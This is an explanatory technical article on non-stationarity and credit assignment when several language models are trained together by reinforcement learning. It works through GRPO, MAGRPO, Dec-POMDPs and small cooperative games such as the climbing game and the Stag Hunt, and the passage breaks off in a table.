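# Non-stationarity and credit assignment when language models are trained together by reinforcement learning

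## How several language models are trained together, and the two problems that arise

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of how several decision-makers can learn from rewards to act in a shared environment. Researchers now apply it to teams of language models, programs that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The models in a team work on the same task and exchange messages or combine their outputs. A rule scores the joint result, and training changes the models so that high-scoring results become more likely.

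In many teams of language models, a designer assigns the roles in prompts and does not train the models further. Training them together lets them adapt to one another. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of a small model to share discoveries without assigned roles. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained one 120-billion-parameter model to play a chief executive and up to eight specialists, in episodes that could last more than five hours.

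Training a team this way creates two problems. The first, *non-stationarity*, is that each model's partners also change their behaviour during training, so what worked earlier may stop working. The second, *credit assignment*, is that one score for the whole team gives little information about which model or message was responsible for it. Defining these problems exactly requires some of the mathematics of training a single model.

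### Reinforcement learning for one language model

An *agent* is a language model, or one role that a model plays, that reads a context and writes messages. Its *policy*, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, gives the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces response $y$ to context $x$. A *rollout* is one complete run on a task, from the prompt to the final reward. The *return*, $G$, is the total reward from a given point in the rollout to its end. If a model writes a program and receives a reward of 1 when the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise, the return is that 1 or 0.

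Training tries to raise the expected return, $J$. The standard tool is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(G-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make response $y$ more probable. It is multiplied by the *advantage*, which is the return minus a reference value $b$ called the *baseline*. The update makes a response more likely if its return is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the same advantage multiplies every token's gradient term.

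The baseline can be any number that does not depend on the response. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook that Amato has since updated, explains that subtracting it leaves the gradient unchanged on average and makes individual estimates less noisy. The reason is short. The probabilities of all responses always sum to one, so

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

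The same cancellation matters again below, for messages that have no effect on the result.

One source of baselines is a *critic*, a second model that learns to predict the return. For language models this is expensive, since the critic is typically as large as the policy itself, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does without one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method, which runs the same task several times and uses the average reward of the group as the baseline. For rollout $k$ with reward $r_k$, the advantage is

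$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If four rollouts of one programming task earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. Every token of the successful program becomes more likely, including those in any clumsy line that didn't affect the result. If all four rollouts fail, or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task.

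Because the advantage comes entirely from this comparison, GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than other methods, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes; *DeepSeekMath* used 64. The usual version of GRPO also limits how strongly one update can respond to a change in a response's probability, and penalizes the model for drifting from a fixed reference model.

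### A team as a Dec-POMDP

In one experiment in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), two models write a program together. A helper agent writes an auxiliary function, and a main agent writes the function that solves the problem. The main agent may call the helper's function, but the two exchange no messages. In the simplest version, each writes once, and the system joins the two pieces of code and scores the whole. If the main agent's code relies on the helper's function doing something it doesn't do, the program can fail even though each piece looks reasonable.

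Researchers describe such a team as a *decentralized partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. "Decentralized" means each agent acts on its own information, and "partially observable" means this information is incomplete. Amato defines the model by the following parts, illustrated here with the programming team.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the programming team |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{I}$ | the set of $n$ agents | the helper and the main agent |
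| $\mathcal{S}$ | the possible states of the task | the problem, its tests and the code so far |
| $\mathcal{A}_i$ | the actions open to agent $i$ | every text that agent could write |
| $T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ | the probability of the next state after joint action $\mathbf{a}$ | how the task changes once both have written |
| $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ | one reward for the joint action | the score of the joined program |
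| $\mathcal{O}_i$ and $O$ | what agent $i$ can observe, and how likely each joint observation is | its own prompt and, in later turns, an error report |
| $\mathcal{H}$ and $\gamma$ | the number of steps, and any discount on later rewards | the number of turns, with no discount |

An agent's *history*, $h_i$, is the sequence of everything it has observed and written. Its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ can use that history and nothing else. The team's joint policy is the product of the separate policies:

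$$\boldsymbol{\pi}(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

The goal is to find the set of policies with the highest expected return. Searching through every possible set is infeasible even for small problems. With four agents, four actions and five observations each, and a history of ten steps, Amato counts about $10^{23{,}517{,}968}$ possible joint policies. Learning methods instead improve the policies step by step from sampled rollouts, without necessarily finding the best set.

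Liu and colleagues use a small game to justify a *shared reward*, one number that every agent receives. Two agents each choose A or B. The team earns 10 if both choose A, 7 if they choose differently and 0 if both choose B. Suppose the designer splits these totals into individual rewards, so that each agent gets 5 when both choose A, but when they differ, the one that chose B gets 6 and the other gets 1. If both are choosing A, either agent can raise its own reward from 5 to 6 by switching to B, so the pair settles on a total of 7 instead of 10. A different split would avoid this, but good splits get harder to find as teams grow and tasks lengthen. With a shared reward, no agent can gain at the team's expense.

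### Three training arrangements

An *independent learner* updates its policy from its own history and reward, and treats the other agents as part of the environment, so any method for training a single model works without modification. The helper's update would use the helper's prompt, its code and the final score, but not the main agent's code.

*Centralized training with decentralized execution* relaxes this only during training. The trainer may use every agent's history, but each policy keeps the form $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ so that each agent can act on its own history afterwards. The trainer typically adds a centralized critic, which predicts the return from all the agents' histories, whereas a local critic uses only one agent's history. The trainer discards the critic after training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this arrangement a design principle that covers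 many algorithms. The extra information does not guarantee a better critic, because the larger input can make learning harder.

*Weight sharing* uses one set of parameters for several roles. Zarov and colleagues do this for the chief executive and all the specialists, so the roles differ only in their prompts and in the histories that build up from them. The policy gradient then adds the contributions of every agent $i$ at every turn $t$ into one update:

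$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i,t} A_{i,t}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})\Big]$$

When roles share weights, a change that helps one role also alters the others. Amato counts weight sharing as a form of centralized training because the shared network is a central component.

The boundary between centralized and decentralized training is loose in practice. Liu and colleagues' method, MAGRPO, keeps separate weights for each agent and uses a group average of joint returns, which they describe as centralized information. Amato, a co-author of that work, classifies MAGRPO as a decentralized policy gradient method. Both descriptions are reasonable because the average comes from the whole team's results, but each agent could compute it from the rewards it already receives.

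### Non-stationarity

The rules of a Dec-POMDP do not change during training. The functions $T$ and $R$ stay fixed, and the same joint action in the same state always has the same expected reward. But agent $i$ chooses only its own part of the joint action. The reward it can expect is an average over what its partners might have seen and might do:

$$\bar{R}_i(h_i, a_i) = \sum_{s,\,\mathbf{h}_{-i}} P(s, \mathbf{h}_{-i} \mid h_i) \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(\mathbf{a}_{-i} \mid \mathbf{h}_{-i})\, R(s, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i})$$

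The subscript $-i$ means every agent except $i$. The partners' policies $\pi_{-i}$ appear in the sum, and over several turns they also affect which histories are likely. The probabilities of agent $i$'s next observation involve the same average. All these quantities change when the partners learn. Non-stationarity is the change in an agent's environment caused by the other agents changing their policies.

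Suppose, as a made-up example, that the main agent can either call the helper's function or solve the whole problem alone. Working alone succeeds half the time. Calling the helper succeeds whenever the helper's function is correct, which early in training is 30% of the time. If the main agent does each equally often, its average reward is 0.4, and the expected advantage of calling the helper is −0.1, so training pushes it to work alone. Later, the helper's function is correct 80% of the time. If the main agent still does each equally often, its average reward is 0.65, and the expected advantage of calling the helper is +0.15. Training now pushes it to call the helper, even though the problem, the tests and the main agent's own code haven't changed.

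However, if the main agent stops calling the helper before the helper improves, the helper's code no longer affects the reward, so the helper has nothing to learn from. The pair then stays with the 50% solution even though they could have learned an 80% solution.

Amato points out that agent $i$ would face an ordinary single-agent problem if its partners stayed fixed. One remedy is therefore to let agents learn in turns, though someone must coordinate the turns. Under mild assumptions, agents that learn simultaneously by taking policy-gradient steps on the same data still reach a local optimum, but it may be a poor one, like the 50% solution.

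A centralized critic removes part of the uncertainty, because it can distinguish a bad call to the helper from a good call that the helper handled badly. The partners still change during training, however, so the critic's predictions go out of date. Sharing weights does not prevent this, since each update to the common parameters can change every partner at once.

### Credit assignment

With a shared reward and a group baseline, all agents in a rollout receive the same advantage. For example, the four earlier rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 could each be a joint attempt by the helper and the main agent. In the successful rollout, the main agent ignored the helper's function and solved the problem alone. Both agents get an advantage of +1.73, so the helper becomes more likely to write a function that nobody used. In one of the failures, the helper's function was correct but the main agent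 misspelled a variable. Both get −0.58, so the helper becomes less likely to write correct code.

These errors cancel over many rollouts. If a message has no effect on the result, its content is unrelated to the advantage, so the updates that make it more likely and those that make it less likely average to zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline does not bias the gradient. But a shared reward makes each agent's learning signal noisier. If the reward is the sum of $n$ independent contributions, one per agent, each with variance $v$, its variance is $nv$, and an agent's own behaviour accounts for only $v$ of that. The number of rollouts an agent needs to detect a given improvement in its own contribution is proportional to the total variance, so an agent in a team of nine needs nine times as many as an agent alone.

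The reward of a real team is not simply the sum of its members' contributions, and no exact law describes how real teams behave. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) also observes informally that when one final reward is spread evenly over a longer record of decisions, the signal for each decision becomes harder to tell from noise. Zhang does not say how quickly this happens as the record grows.

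A signal shared by the whole team can be enough to learn from. Jha and colleagues run eight independent team attempts at each problem and give every token in an attempt that team's advantage. Behaviour common to successful and failed teams cancels out, so training reinforces the behaviour that distinguishes the successful ones. Zarov and colleagues also don't estimate individual contributions, and their teams' average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 training steps. This is good evidence that team training doesn't need individual credit, but it does not settle whether individual credit would have reached the same score with fewer rollouts, or a higher one with the same number.

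Credit assignment can mean dividing the reward between agents, such as a helper and the main agent; across turns, such as a first draft and its revision after an error report; or across tokens, such as a misspelled variable and the correct code around it. A method may address one of these and not the others. For instance, giving each agent its own advantage still leaves every token of that agent's message with the same value. According to Zhang's (2026) survey of credit assignment, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, rollouts of tool-using agents typically last from 10 to more than 100 turns. Under a single final reward, a wrong tool call on turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of sound actions after it.

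One precise meaning of credit is *counterfactual*: the difference between what happened and what would have happened had an agent acted differently or been absent. Take a *decision point*, a moment at which one agent reads a context and writes one message. Hold the situation before it fixed, replace the message $a$ with an alternative $a'$, let the rollout continue, and compare the expected returns:

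$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[G \mid a] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid a']$$

How much credit an agent's output deserves depends on the alternative it is compared with. A mediocre helper function deserves much credit if the alternative is an empty file, but none if it is a better function. Credit also depends on how the other agents behave afterwards, so non-stationarity affects credit assignment: the credit for a given message can change as the other agents learn.

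### What is different about language models

Researchers studied both problems for decades in small games, robots and video games, where an agent usually picks from a small set of moves. A language model produces text, so an action can be defined as either a single token or a complete message. Using tokens keeps the set of choices manageable but requires a very long sequence of them, while using complete messages leaves few decisions, each with an enormous number of options. Liu and colleagues chose complete messages, partly because a reward for half a sentence is rarely meaningful, and they call the best choice an open question.

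The number of possible responses rules out some older methods. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) writes a model's vocabulary as $\mathcal{V}$ and its maximum response length as $M$, which gives $|\mathcal{V}|^M$ responses of full length. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a 200-token message, that is about $10^{1035}$. COMA, a method from 2018, computes an agent's credit by averaging over the actions it could have taken. This is easy with four possible actions, but a language model has too many possible responses to list. Only a few can be sampled, so the estimate of credit depends on which ones are drawn.

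Samples also take a lot of time and compute to produce. In one setup that the credit survey cites, software-engineering agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per rollout. In a team, the slowest agent can hold up the whole rollout, and Zhang's survey of team training finds that producing rollouts takes most of the training time. It is therefore often impractical to collect enough samples to average away the noise of a shared reward.

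Language models, however, start joint training with useful skills rather than random behaviour. Both programming agents can already write working Python, so a group of rollouts has a fair chance of containing a success. Relying on existing skills also has a drawback. In *DeepSeekMath*, training a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO made the majority answer among several samples more accurate, but did not raise the chance that at least one sample was correct. If the same is true of teams, training mostly strengthens forms of cooperation that the models already produce occasionally, and a form that never appears in a rollout earns no credit. Keeping the models close to their starting points would slow the changes that partners must adapt to, but it would also limit what they can learn. To encourage larger changes, Liu and colleagues removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

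Finally, an agent's history is mostly text, so a critic or another language model can read it directly, and a trainer can measure counterfactual credit by copying a conversation up to some message and continuing it differently. To compare two messages fairly, the trainer has to restore the environment along with the conversation, because the text may leave out things that affect the outcome, such as the contents of a file or the state of a web page. In a small example from the credit survey, a hidden switch, on or off with equal chance, determines which of two messages an agent sends, and the recorded reward is always 1. The message sent when the switch is on could be better on average by one half or worse by one half, and the record would be the same, so no analysis of the text alone can determine which is true.

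## Small games that show what goes wrong when agents learn separately

Games with two agents and a few actions show the problems of joint training most clearly, because every possible reward fits in a table. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the *climbing game*, which researchers still use. Two agents each choose A, B or C at the same time, and both receive the reward in the cell for their pair of actions.

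| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B | Agent 2 chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 chooses B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1 chooses C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

### How two learners miss the best outcome

The best result is 11, when both choose A. But A is a dangerous choice, because the team loses 30 if the partner chooses B. Suppose both agents start by choosing at random. Agent 1's average reward for each action is then:

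- A: (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33
- B: (−30 + 7 + 6)/3 = −5.67
- C: (0 + 0 + 5)/3 = 1.67

Agent 2's column averages are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Both agents therefore learn to choose C, which earns 5. Once agent 2 reliably chooses C, agent 1 can do better with B, which earns 6. Once agent 1 reliably chooses B, agent 2 can do better by switching to B, which earns 7. The pair stops there, and if either agent now tries A alone, the team gets −30.

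A set of policies is a *Nash equilibrium* if no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. The climbing game has one equilibrium with a payoff of 7 and another with a payoff of 11, and both agents must switch actions to get from the first to the second. If agent 2 chooses only between A and B, A is agent 1's best action only when agent 2 chooses A more than 73% of the time.

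Claus and Boutilier saw this sequence in agents that used *Q-learning*. Such an agent keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, chooses actions with higher estimates more often, and explores less as training continues. Agents that could also see their partner's past actions, and so learn the whole table, did little better in their experiments, because each still chose the best reply to the partner's past behaviour. Agents can sometimes reach 11 by luck. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, tuned the exploration schedule for the best results, and plain Q-learning then did so in 16% of 500 trials.

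This effect is called *relative overgeneralization*. It occurs when agents prefer a worse equilibrium to the best one because each agent's action in the worse one earns more, on average, when paired with arbitrary actions by its partners. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, credit the idea to Wiegand (2004).

Under a shared reward, random play can mislead both agents only if each has at least three actions. Suppose each agent has two actions, and the reward is $g$ at the good equilibrium, $w$ at the worse one, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ at the two mismatches. Random play misleads agent 1 if $g + m_1 < w + m_2$, and agent 2 if $g + m_2 < w + m_1$. Adding the two conditions gives $g < w$, which contradicts the assumption that $g$ is better.

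Wei and Luke expect the effect more often when agents have many actions, as language models do. For instance, a helper and a main agent might do best by passing data in a compact format that both understand, but either one does worse if it adopts the format alone. But language models don't start by choosing at random, so the outcome depends on how often the partner already uses the format before joint training.

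### Why a partner's learning does not bias the gradient

*Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, 2014; first appeared in 2000) proved that when agents use policy gradients and share a reward, learning separately produces exactly the same updates as a single learner that adjusts all their policies together. For these agents, non-stationarity therefore doesn't explain the result of 7, even though each agent's best action changes as its partner learns.

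The proof takes one step. The joint policy is the product of the agents' policies, so its logarithm is a sum. If each agent has its own parameters, $\theta_i$ appears in only one term of that sum:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \boldsymbol{\pi}(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \nabla_{\theta_i} \sum_j \log \pi_j(a_j \mid h_j) = \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

Agent $i$'s part of the gradient of the team's expected return is therefore

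$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\Big[(G-b)\sum_t \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})\Big].$$

An independent learner can calculate everything inside the brackets from its own history and the shared return. The result holds only if all agents receive the same return and the rollouts come from everyone's current policies. When a partner's policy changes, the correct gradient changes too, but the next batch of rollouts already reflects this.

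When both agents in the climbing game choose at random, their gradients correctly point toward higher expected team reward, but that direction leads away from the reward of 11. A single program that adjusted both agents' probabilities by gradient ascent would follow the same path. A centralized critic doesn't change the direction either. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this game to show that local and centralized critics give the same policy gradient in expectation.

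Peshkin and colleagues also proved that every *strict* Nash equilibrium, where any change by one agent makes the result worse, is a local optimum for these learners. The climbing game's equilibrium with reward 7 is strict. Poor equilibria that aren't strict are easier to leave. In a second game, agent 1 chooses between a safe branch that gives a reward of 5 and a risky branch. In the risky branch, each agent picks one of two actions, and they receive 10 if their actions match and −10 if they don't. As long as agent 2 picks each action at least a quarter of the time, agent 1 does best by choosing the safe branch. If agent 1 always does so, agent 2 has no reason to commit to either action.

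In a sample run, the agents first moved towards the safe branch. But their policies always gave every action some probability, so agent 1 still took the risky branch occasionally, and agent 2 still gained from committing to one action. In all ten runs, the pair ended close to 10. Similarly, a main agent that still calls its helper occasionally can keep the helper learning, but when rollouts take a lot of compute, many batches may contain no such call.

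### Large steps, old data and slow critics

The gradient gives the right direction only for very small steps from the current policies. Real training takes larger steps, often reuses rollouts, and may rely on a critic trained on earlier rollouts. Each of these reintroduces non-stationarity.

Take a made-up task in which exactly one of two agents must answer a request. If they answer with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the team succeeds with probability

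$$J = p(1-q) + q(1-p) = p + q - 2pq.$$

| Agent 1 answers | Agent 2 answers | Team succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.495 |

When both agents start at 0.4, each gradient is $1 - 2(0.4) = 0.2$, so both should answer more often. Moving to 0.8 would help if only one agent did it, but when both do, they interfere with each other and success falls to 0.32. Both can safely move to 0.45 together.

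If both agents raise their probability by $d$, success changes by $0.4d - 2d^2$. The term $0.4d$ is the sum of the gains each agent would get by changing alone. The term $-2d^2$ arises because both agents change at once, and neither agent's gradient includes it. When $d$ exceeds 0.2, this loss is larger than the gains, so success falls. A team of $n$ agents has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs that can interact in this way, so in a large team, a limit on each agent's step can still allow a large and harmful joint change. Updating the agents in turn, as in the later section on ReMA, removes the interaction within an update but requires fresh rollouts for each turn.

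Old data can cause a similar error even when the agent itself takes no large step. While the partner answers 40% of the time, answering succeeds with probability 0.6 and staying silent with probability 0.4. If the partner then moves to answering 80% of the time, answering succeeds with probability 0.2 and staying silent with probability 0.8. An agent that trains on the old rollouts will answer more often when it should answer less. A local critic that learned from those rollouts makes the same mistake until it has seen enough new ones. In this one-step task, a critic that sees both actions would avoid the mistake. The section on CoLLM compares the two kinds of critic on language models.

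Many older methods relied on *experience replay*, which stores past interactions and trains on them repeatedly. One way to correct for a changed partner is to weight each stored interaction by the current probability of the partner's action divided by its probability when the interaction was stored. In the example, interactions in which the partner stayed silent get a weight of $0.2/0.6 = 1/3$, and those in which it answered get $0.8/0.4 = 2$. The estimated success of answering becomes $0.6 \times 1/3 = 0.2$, which is correct. Another approach gives the learner the age of each stored interaction as an input, so it can learn how rewards have changed.

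Computing the weights requires the partner's old and new probabilities, so the agent is no longer fully independent. The weights are also harder to use with language models, because the weight for a long message is the product of one ratio per token. This product easily becomes extremely large or small, so a few rollouts dominate the estimate.

### What theory guarantees

Before the climbing game was introduced, Tan's 1993 paper *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compared independent learners with better-informed ones by training simulated hunters to catch prey on a grid. When one hunter could catch the prey alone, sharing experience or policies made learning faster but did not improve the final result. Tan then made the task require two hunters to close in on the same prey. With two prey on the grid, independent hunters each learned to approach one directly, and they failed whenever they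 chased different ones. Hunters that could also see their partner learned more slowly at first but ended up performing much better.

Tan attributed the failure to independent hunters not being able to tell whether their partner was nearby or far away. The experiment is therefore better evidence about missing information than about non-stationarity. Language-model teams can face the same problem when one agent's prompt leaves out what another is doing, and slower or more careful updates won't add that information to the prompt.

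The formal argument that non-stationarity is harmful concerns the *Markov property*, which holds when the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Proofs that Q-learning finds the best policy for a single agent rely on this property. *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* (Laurent et al., 2011) sets out formal conditions under which an independent learner's environment loses it. In the answering task, for example, the agent receives the same request each time, but its reward for answering depends on whether its partner currently answers 40% or 80% of the time. That rate depends on the rewards the partner received earlier in training, which the agent cannot tell from the request. Policy-gradient agents avoid much of the problem if they use fresh rollouts, because they do not assume that earlier rewards still apply.

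A more positive result comes from Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*. A *Markov potential game* is one with a single function $\Phi$ that records the effect of any agent's change of policy. If agent $i$ switches from $\pi_i$ to $\pi_i'$ while the others stay the same, its expected return $V^i$ changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$:

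$$V^i_s(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V^i_s(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \Phi_s(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi_s(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

Any team with a shared reward meets this condition, since $\Phi$ can be the team's expected return. Leonardos and colleagues proved that independent agents updating at the same time reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing alone. The proof bounds the number of updates at order $1/\epsilon^2$ with exact gradients and $1/\epsilon^6$ with gradients estimated from samples, so halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the bound by 4 and 64 respectively.

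The proof treats the agents' separate updates as gradient ascent on $\Phi$, much as Peshkin and colleagues treated them as gradient ascent on the team's return. It guarantees an equilibrium but not a good one. In the climbing game, the theorem allows agents to end with a payoff of either 7 or 11.

The theorem also assumes that every agent sees the full state, and that each policy is a table with a separate probability for every action in every state. A language model sees only its own context, and each of its parameters affects many responses. Peshkin and colleagues proved that when policies have a restricted form, learning can stop at a point that is not even a Nash equilibrium, because an agent would have to pass through worse policies to reach a better one. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect that simultaneous learning can be stable, but it does not guarantee stability for teams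 of language models.

### Older remedies

Since relative overgeneralization comes from averaging over a partner's bad choices, one remedy is to give bad results less weight. *Hysteretic* learning does this with two learning rates. An agent moves its estimate $Q(a)$ towards a reward $r$ by

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \begin{cases} \alpha\,(r - Q(a)) & \text{if } r \ge Q(a) \\ \beta\,(r - Q(a)) & \text{if } r < Q(a) \end{cases}$$

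where $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$. Suppose $\beta$ is a tenth of $\alpha$ and the partner in the climbing game still chooses at random. Agent 1's estimate for A settles where upward and downward corrections balance:

$$11 - Q = 0.1\,(Q + 30) + 0.1\,Q$$

This gives 6.67 for A, 4.76 for B and 4.17 for C, so agent 1 now prefers A. Agent 2 also prefers A, so both can choose it right away and receive 11.

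In trials by Matignon and colleagues with fixed rewards, hysteretic learners always reached the reward of 11. They succeeded in 82% of trials when the reward for both agents choosing B became random, with an average of 7, and in none when they played a fully random version of the game. An optimistic agent has trouble telling a lucky reward from a good joint action. Language models could have the same trouble if weak tests sometimes pass a faulty program.

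*Lenient* learning makes the optimism temporary. A lenient agent ignores most low rewards early in training, when its partner is probably still exploring, and ignores fewer of them as it gains experience with an action. In Wei and Luke's version, the agent gradually shifts from judging an action by its highest reward to judging it by its average. The agent falls back into relative overgeneralization if it becomes strict too early, and it overestimates actions with noisy rewards if it stays lenient too long.

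The same idea works for policy gradients. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) compared policy-gradient training with and without an optimistic update on a repeated version of the climbing game. The optimistic method reached the best outcome, with a return of 275, while the other methods got 150 or 175. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) uses 25-round episodes for this game, and at that length 275 is 11 per round and 175 is 7.

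Limiting the size of updates worked surprisingly well on larger problems. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of video-game battles, each agent controls one unit and sees only part of the map. In 2020, de Witt and colleagues reported that independent learners using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) matched or beat leading centralized methods on many of its tasks. GRPO takes its limit on updates from PPO. Independent PPO probably did well because this limit kept each agent's partners from changing too much between updates. PPO also discards its rollouts after a few updates, so the data was never very old.

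This history shows that independent learning can work well even though each agent's environment is non-stationary. The climbing game is still just as hard, because small steps help agents keep improving the team's return, and a pair near the equilibrium at 7 can improve only by moving closer to it.

### Cooperation with an unpredictable partner

Agents that reach a good outcome may not stay there. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) analyses how noise from a learning partner might destroy existing cooperation. Its main example is the *Stag Hunt*, in which two agents each choose Stag or Hare. Each gets 5 if both choose Stag. An agent that chooses Stag alone gets −5, and an agent that chooses Hare gets 2 whatever its partner chooses. Each agent receives its own reward rather than a shared team reward.

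If the partner chooses Stag with probability $q$, Stag's average reward is $5q - 5(1-q)$, which equals Hare's reward of 2 when $q = 0.7$. If a partner that usually cooperates explores so much that it chooses Stag only 65% of the time, Stag's average reward is 1.5, so training pushes the agent towards Hare. As the agent chooses Hare more often, the partner's average reward for Stag falls too, and cooperation can collapse. The gradient would favour Stag again if the partner returned to choosing it more than 70% of the time, so Ganguly and colleagues overstate the problem when they describe the collapse as irreversible for ordinary policy-gradient learners.

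The "price of paranoia" is the total reward when both agents cooperate divided by the total when both always play safe. Without noise, it is 10/4 = 2.5 in this game. Ganguly and colleagues point out that making agents cautious about variable rewards increases the danger that they play safe, because Stag is the only action whose reward varies. For example, if an agent subtracts a tenth of the standard deviation from each action's average reward, Stag is worthwhile only if its partner chooses Stag at least about 74% of the time, up from 70%.

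They propose to apply the caution to the update instead. Their method multiplies the advantage of Stag by

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1 + \beta\,\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is a running estimate of how often the partner chooses Stag and $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. With $\beta = 1$ and $\hat{p} = 0.7$, updates after choosing Stag shrink by about 17%. Updates after choosing Hare keep their full size.

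Ganguly and colleagues conclude that this lowers the 70% threshold, but the conclusion depends on the baseline. If the baseline equals the agent's current average reward, the better action has a positive advantage and the worse one a negative advantage. Shrinking one of them changes the speed of learning but not its direction, so the threshold stays at 70%. The threshold falls only if the baseline is above 2, for example because it still includes rewards from earlier cooperation, and rises if the baseline is below 2. The size of the claimed effect is also uncertain, because for $\beta = 1$ their formula gives a threshold of 68% but their table of predictions lists 58%.

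Their experiments trained agents for 3,000 episodes against a partner that drew a new random strategy at each step and never learned, so they do not test the central claim about learning partners. With $\beta = 1$, the agent chose Stag more than 92% of the time even under heavy noise, compared with about 63% to 75% for ordinary PPO. But always cooperating is not clearly the right response to such a partner. If the partner chooses Stag half the time, Stag yields 0 on average and Hare yields 2. In a separate comparison, ordinary learners still cooperated more than 90% of the time with 40% partner noise, which is hard to reconcile with the predicted collapse. The arithmetic of the threshold is sound and gives a plausible way for cooperation to break down, but testing whether this happens in practice would require training both agents at once. None of these experiments used language models.

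## MAGRPO: two models trained on one shared return

Multi-Agent GRPO (MAGRPO) applies the shared-reward approach to language models and adds very little to single-model training. Liu and colleagues released the paper in 2025, and the AI conference AAAI published it in March 2026.

### One training step

The trainer picks a task and writes a prompt for each agent. Every agent then samples a group of $K$ responses without seeing what the others write. In the programming team, the trainer joins the helper's first response to the main agent's first, the second to the second, and so on, and then scores the $K$ programs. If $G_t^{(k)}$ is the return of joint rollout $k$ from turn $t$ onwards, its advantage is

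$$A_t^{(k)} = G_t^{(k)} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K} G_t^{(l)}$$

and every agent $i$ uses that same advantage to update its own parameters:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_t A_t^{(k)}\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log \pi_{\theta_i}\big(a_{i,t}^{(k)} \mid h_{i,t}^{(k)}\big)\Big]$$

Suppose four joined programs score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.4, 0, −0.1 and −0.3. Training then makes both halves of the first program more likely and both halves of the last less likely. The group's open-source software defaults to two agents with four responses each, according to OpenMLRL's *REINFORCE Finetuning*.

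Unlike the version of GRPO described earlier, MAGRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so a group of nearly equal scores produces a small update instead of a magnified one. It also doesn't limit how far a response's probability can move, because it trains only on rollouts from the current policies. OpenMLRL's *Multi-Agent REINFORCE* therefore presents MAGRPO as REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with a group average as the baseline.

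That average includes the rollout's own return, so it isn't quite independent of the response. This is harmless because, with $K$ rollouts, the advantage equals $(K-1)/K$ times the gap between a rollout's return and the average of the others. With four rollouts, the expected single-turn update therefore has the right direction and three quarters of its full length.

### The case against separate rewards

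Liu and colleagues argue for a shared reward using the matrix game described in the introduction. They compare two ways of splitting the game's team payoffs between the agents.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | Team reward | Safe split | Harmful split |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 10 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
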